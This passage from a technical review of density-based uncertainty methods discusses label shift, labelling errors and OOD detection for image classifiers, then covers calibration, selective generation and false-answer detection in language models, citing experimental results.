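Density depends only on the inputs, so it can't detect a change in which labels are correct for them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the extreme example of relabeling all cats as "dogs" and all dogs as "cats" without changing the pictures. A classifier that was right 95% of the time would then be right 5% of the time. But any density score would have the same distribution as before, so its AUROC for separating old inputs from new ones would be 0.5, however good the density estimator was.

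Realistic cases are less dramatic. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a model that predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications. If doctors start counting more conditions as complications, some of the old predictions become wrong even though the patients are just like earlier ones. In the street example, a city might start classifying minibuses as buses instead of cars.

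*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that detecting this kind of change requires labelled data. Its own monitor, which tracks how much each feature contributes to the predictions, can't detect it either. But a large change can be detected with few labels. If a classifier used to be 95% accurate, its accuracy on 100 recent inputs would normally vary by about 2 percentage points from sample to sample, so a fall to 85% would stand out.

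### Wrong or ambiguous labels in dense regions

If the people who labelled the training data called every minibus a car, the classifier will make the same mistake with high confidence in a region full of training examples. It would appear well calibrated on held-out data with the same labelling error. The only way to find the problem is to have someone check the labels again.

Scattered training errors may be examples that the network already misclassifies. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore recommend leaving out misclassified training examples when fitting a monitor. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tended to be outliers that made the familiar region look too large. With them left out, a simple monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision.

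Ambiguous inputs can also lie in dense regions. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with its own valid label. Softmax confidence is usually low for these photographs, as it should be. But Li, Lu and colleagues found that softmax confidence and similar scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A separate density score, as in DDU, is useful for telling the two apart.

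### Tracking errors instead of origin

A defender of density correction can reply that its purpose is to make confidence match accuracy, which doesn't require identifying OOD inputs. It's enough if density falls as errors become more common.

Guérin and colleagues argue convincingly that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every in-distribution one. When the OOD data came from new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the typical test, because networks also misclassify some in-distribution inputs. Under covariate shift, it also rejected many correct predictions.

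Their experiment with brightened CIFAR-10 images shows a case where the reply works. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. These images don't become OOD at any obvious point, and a confidence correction doesn't need one. It only has to lower the average confidence from about 0.94 to about 0.38 as the images get brighter. Bui and Liu found that likelihood fell steadily as corruption increased, so density can provide the signal for this.

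Density-based correction works only if inputs with the same density have similar error rates, whatever made them unusual. Suppose moderately brightened vehicles and unknown objects have the same density and the same logits. The right confidence is about 0.80 for the vehicles and 0 for the unknown objects, but the correction must give both the same value. If 10% of these inputs are unknown objects, the best single confidence is 0.72, and if half are, it is 0.40. The correction therefore depends on the mix of inputs, which can change after deployment.

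In practice, different kinds of shift produce similar scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that Mahalanobis distance and other scores separated CIFAR-10 from many kinds of OOD data, but the scores for those kinds overlapped heavily. Even a classifier trained to identify the kind of OOD data from these scores did much worse than their high AUROCs for OOD detection would suggest.

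The skin-lesion study also counts against the reply. Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) between how much an ink colour reduced accuracy and how well Mahalanobis distance detected it. Purple ink reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, although both were harder to detect than red. The correlation comes from only a few colours, so its exact value means little, but it shows that the relation seen with brightness can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

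The reply is therefore convincing for gradual changes to known classes, provided that someone has measured how accuracy and density change together. In the other situations, a correction needs further evidence:

| Situation | Density reading | True risk of error | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, gradually corrupted | Falls with severity | Rises with severity | Labelled examples at several severities |
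| New class with distinctive features | Low | Certain error | Human review to identify the class |
| New class that shares features with a known one | High | Certain error | Features from a more broadly trained network, and examples of likely new classes |
| Image altered to mislead | Low or high | High | Tests against attackers who know about the correction |
| Rare but valid group | Often low | Varies by group | Accuracy and confidence for each group |
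| Harmless change of style or setting | Often low | Low | A small labelled sample from the new setting |
| Changed labelling rule | Unchanged | Possibly very high | Recent labels, and notice of changed definitions |
| Systematic labelling error in a dense region | High | High | An independent check of the labels |
| Ambiguous input in a dense region | High | High | Softmax entropy, or another view of the object |

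## Language models and other large pretrained models

Most of the classifiers so far learned from one known set of labelled images, so fitting a density to their training data was straightforward. A large language model first learns from a vast collection of text, its pretraining corpus. Developers may then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set for a particular task. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out that the pretraining corpus is usually not public. They add that even a public corpus would be a doubtful standard, because a model can do badly on tasks its corpus covers.

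Researchers fit the density to a reference set smaller than the pretraining corpus, such as the fine-tuning examples or the model's own correct answers. A low density then means only that a text is unlike the reference set. If a company fine-tunes a model on insurance claims and fits a density to them, a recipe will have a low density, even though the pretraining corpus probably contained thousands of recipes.

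Some detectors built on vision-language models need no reference examples. Models such as CLIP turn images and text into vectors in the same space, and *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that compare an image with the names of the known classes. If those names are "car", "bus" and "truck", an image counts as unfamiliar when it is unlike all three. A vintage car could easily pass as familiar, even if the user has photographed few of them.

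### Turning a text into features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. There are several ways to get a density score from these vectors:

- **One marker token.** Some models add a marker at the start of the text, and its final-layer vector represents the whole text.
- **The last token.** Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, use its final-layer vector.
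- **The average vector.** Averaging the vectors of all the tokens gives one point per text.
- **Every token separately.** Vazhentsev and colleagues compute a distance for each token, then average the distances. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors models that control robots, takes the largest distance instead.

Averaging token vectors can hide unusual tokens. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an answer has two tokens with values of 4 and −4. Their average is 0, which looks typical, but each token has a squared distance of 16 from the mean. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that token-level distances beat averaged vectors on nearly every dataset, and that middle layers usually worked better than the last one.

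### Adding the labels of the neighbours

Text classification is the closest case to image classification. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* proposes kNN-UE, which multiplies the logits by

(α/K) · (e^(−d₁/τ) + … + e^(−d_K/τ)) + λ · (S/K + b).

Here d₁ to d_K are the distances to the K nearest training examples, and S is the number of those examples whose label matches the prediction. Held-out examples determine α, τ, λ and b.

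For example, a film review with logits (4, 0) for "positive" and "negative" has a plain softmax confidence of 0.98. With K = 3, α = λ = 0.5, τ = 1 and b = 0.1, if all three neighbours are positive and 0.7 away, the multiplier is 0.80 and the confidence is 0.96. If the neighbours are negative and at the same distance, the multiplier is 0.30 and the confidence is 0.77. Density-Aware Calibration (DAC) uses only distances, so it would give the same confidence in both cases.

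The experiments covered three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, classifying how two sentences relate, and finding names in text. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Test data | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Density-Softmax | DAC | kNN-UE without labels | kNN-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.42 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant reviews (shifted) | 4.69 | 5.10 | 4.99 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 1.45 |
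| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 8.36 | 2.73 | 8.42 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (shifted) | 9.77 | 3.92 | 10.09 | 2.27 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| Names in broadcast news | 7.79 | 5.34 | 7.32 | 1.62 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| Names in phone calls (shifted) | 21.20 | 19.69 | 24.40 | 14.42 | 14.61 | 14.15 |

Density-Softmax is about as badly calibrated as the plain softmax. kNN-UE has its clearest lead over DAC on the two sets of reviews. Elsewhere the two are close, with DAC slightly ahead on broadcast news. Adding the neighbours' labels lowers ECE most on broadcast news, from 3.37% to 1.78%, but raises it slightly on MNLI. Temperature scaling may have been poorly fitted, since its ECE on MNLI had a standard deviation of 1.86 across five runs, compared with 0.61 for the uncorrected network. The advantage over a well-chosen single temperature could therefore be smaller than it looks.

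Adding the labels mainly lowers confidence in wrong predictions. On the restaurant reviews, average confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for wrong predictions and from 0.95 to 0.93 for correct ones.

kNN-UE was also much faster than DAC, which searched for neighbours at every layer in these tests. Processing the MNLI test set took 9 seconds with kNN-UE, 785 with DAC and 8 with no correction. Finding names requires a search for every token, which doubled the time, so the researchers also tried faster, approximate searches. The fastest found only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours in broadcast news, yet ECE rose only from 1.78% to 2.14%. The exact neighbours evidently matter little. Since the constant λb acts much like a fixed temperature, shuffling the neighbours among inputs would be a useful control here too.

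*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) builds labels and distance into the softmax. It replaces the base e with 2 + q, where q measures how consistently the nearest training examples support the prediction, and multiplies the logits by a distance factor d. When the nearest example is farther away than any distance seen in the labelled data, d is 0 and all classes get equal probability. DAC never makes the probabilities fully equal because its temperature has a ceiling. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) reports that an estimator based on this function, when added to pretrained language models, was more robust to covariate shift and OOD inputs than softmax-based calibration.

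### Withholding summaries and translations

In text generation, the usual counterpart to softmax confidence is perplexity, which is low when the model gave each output token a high probability. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one model to summarise BBC articles and trained another to translate English into French. They found that perplexity was a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs.

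An alternative method averages the final-layer vectors separately for the input and the output, and fits one Gaussian to each kind of average. It then takes the Mahalanobis distance to this Gaussian and subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of web text. Because each distance reflects a log density, the difference ranks texts by the ratio of background density to in-distribution density, with web text used as a proxy for p_out.

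The table gives AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles, using the vectors of the generated summaries:

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative to web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

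An AUROC of 0.424 means perplexity was usually lower on the CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC ones. For some CNN articles, the summary was just "All images are copyrighted".

In translation, the input's relative distance detected computer manuals and similar text with an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.343 for perplexity. Neither measure detected legal texts well (0.389 and 0.392). But the legal texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them particularly well, so there was little reason to withhold the translations.

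Ren and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict output quality, which they measured with human ratings for summaries and an automatic measure for translations. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The distance is based on the output for summaries and on the input for translations.

| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, in-domain | Translations, all sources |
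|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of the two percentiles | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Distance is almost useless for predicting summary quality among BBC articles alone. It helps when the sources are mixed, because summaries of articles from unfamiliar sources tend to be worse. Adding the two scores' percentiles gives most of the benefit of both, and a system can use the sum to withhold the lowest-ranked outputs.

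### Density scores for judging answers

Distances between whole texts have done badly at picking out false answers, which is why Vazhentsev and colleagues moved to tokens and added supervision:

1. Have the model answer a set of training questions, and score each answer for correctness.
2. At each layer, fit a Gaussian to the token vectors of the good answers only.
3. For a new answer, average the tokens' Mahalanobis distances at each layer. The relative version subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian.
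4. Compress the layer scores to ten numbers and use linear regression to predict the quality of the answer. The probability of the whole answer can be an extra input.

Fitting the Gaussians to both good and bad answers, instead of only good ones, made results much worse on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The table shows prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst ones first. In the last column, the training questions came only from other datasets.

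| Questions | Answer probability | Relative distances | Both | Both, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | not tested |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | not tested |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

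Adding distances to the answer's probability helps a lot on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but very little on trivia, where probability already works well. On most datasets, 200 to 500 scored answers gave results almost as good as several thousand. But the answers need to come from similar questions. When the training questions came from elsewhere, the combined score did worse on TruthfulQA than probability alone. Another way of combining distances and probability did better, with 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU.

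The method adds 5% to 8% to the computing time, while methods that sample several answers add at least 315%. It can also check individual claims within a long answer. On this task, the AUROC was 0.647 for the distances alone, 0.716 for a probability-based score, and 0.750 for the best combination.

Density does much worse without labelled mistakes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on 12 combinations of dataset and model. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in ten of the 12. The researchers suggest this is because the same model produces both true and false answers, so a false answer's internal vectors need not be unusual. They tested only three older models, each with at most 13 billion parameters.

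Nielsen and colleagues report much better results for a density model on the hidden states of four small models. Its AUROC for detecting false answers was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three question sets and between 0.66 and 0.81 on TruthfulQA. However, they trained it on both true and false answers. Part of the training objective pushes false answers into low-density regions, while a small network learns which features to use. This makes the method closer to a trained classifier than to a test of whether false answers naturally lie in sparse regions.

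### Unfamiliar questions and false answers

A model can give a wrong answer to a very common question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. That association helps a model answer correctly that he studied there, but it can also lead the model to answer falsely that he was born there. Conversely, a model may correctly add two long numbers that nobody has written down together.

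Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B by how strongly each answer depended on the subject of the question. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and recorded how much the predicted answer changed. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often a subject appears in the pretraining corpus:

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Wrong, strong association | Wrong, weak association |
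|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Familiarity is therefore a useful guide to accuracy on average, but it can't identify errors that come from strong associations. Classifiers trained on the last token's vector separated correct answers from weak-association errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from strong-association errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49.

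Some of this contrast follows from how the researchers defined the two groups, since the blocking test measures internal processing. Still, the trained classifiers could barely separate strong-association errors from correct answers, even with 1,000 labelled examples of each kind of answer, so an unsupervised density score on the same vectors is unlikely to do better. Checking the fact in a reliable source would catch the Chicago error.

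### Correcting probabilities in open-ended answers

Defining the confidence of a free-form answer takes care because many wordings can express the same answer. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and two other wordings of that answer each have a probability of 0.2, the confidence in Paris should be 0.8. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends measuring calibration over groups of answers with the same meaning, or over single claims in longer texts.

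One way to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer is to sample several answers and count how many agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains why this estimate can be well calibrated, but its results assume that the questions are in-distribution. Asking the model to state a probability in words can be worse. In *GrACE* (2025), this method was the worst calibrated of those compared, and most of the stated probabilities were above 0.9.

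Additional training can improve calibration under shift without using density. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another. Its method had an average ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.085 after ordinary training on human preferences. *CALIBER* (2026) also improved stated confidences on unfamiliar question sets, but noticeable errors remained.

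The methods closest to density correction use the model's accuracy on similar questions. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) groups questions with similar vectors and uses the model's accuracy in each group as the target confidence. If the model gets 30 of 50 questions about medieval kings right, the target is 0.60, regardless of how close together the questions' vectors are. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) also correct confidence within groups of questions and answers, and prove guarantees for their method.

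No published evidence seems to show that adjusting a language model's probabilities by training-data density improves calibration in open-ended generation. The kNN-UE experiments covered only classification, and the scores proposed by Ren and colleagues and by Vazhentsev and colleagues rank outputs without giving the probability that they are right. A direct test would fit two corrections to the same graded answers, one using the answer's probability alone and one using both probability and density, then compare their calibration on a new kind of question. Researchers could run this test on open models, but users of most commercial models can't see the internal vectors it requires.
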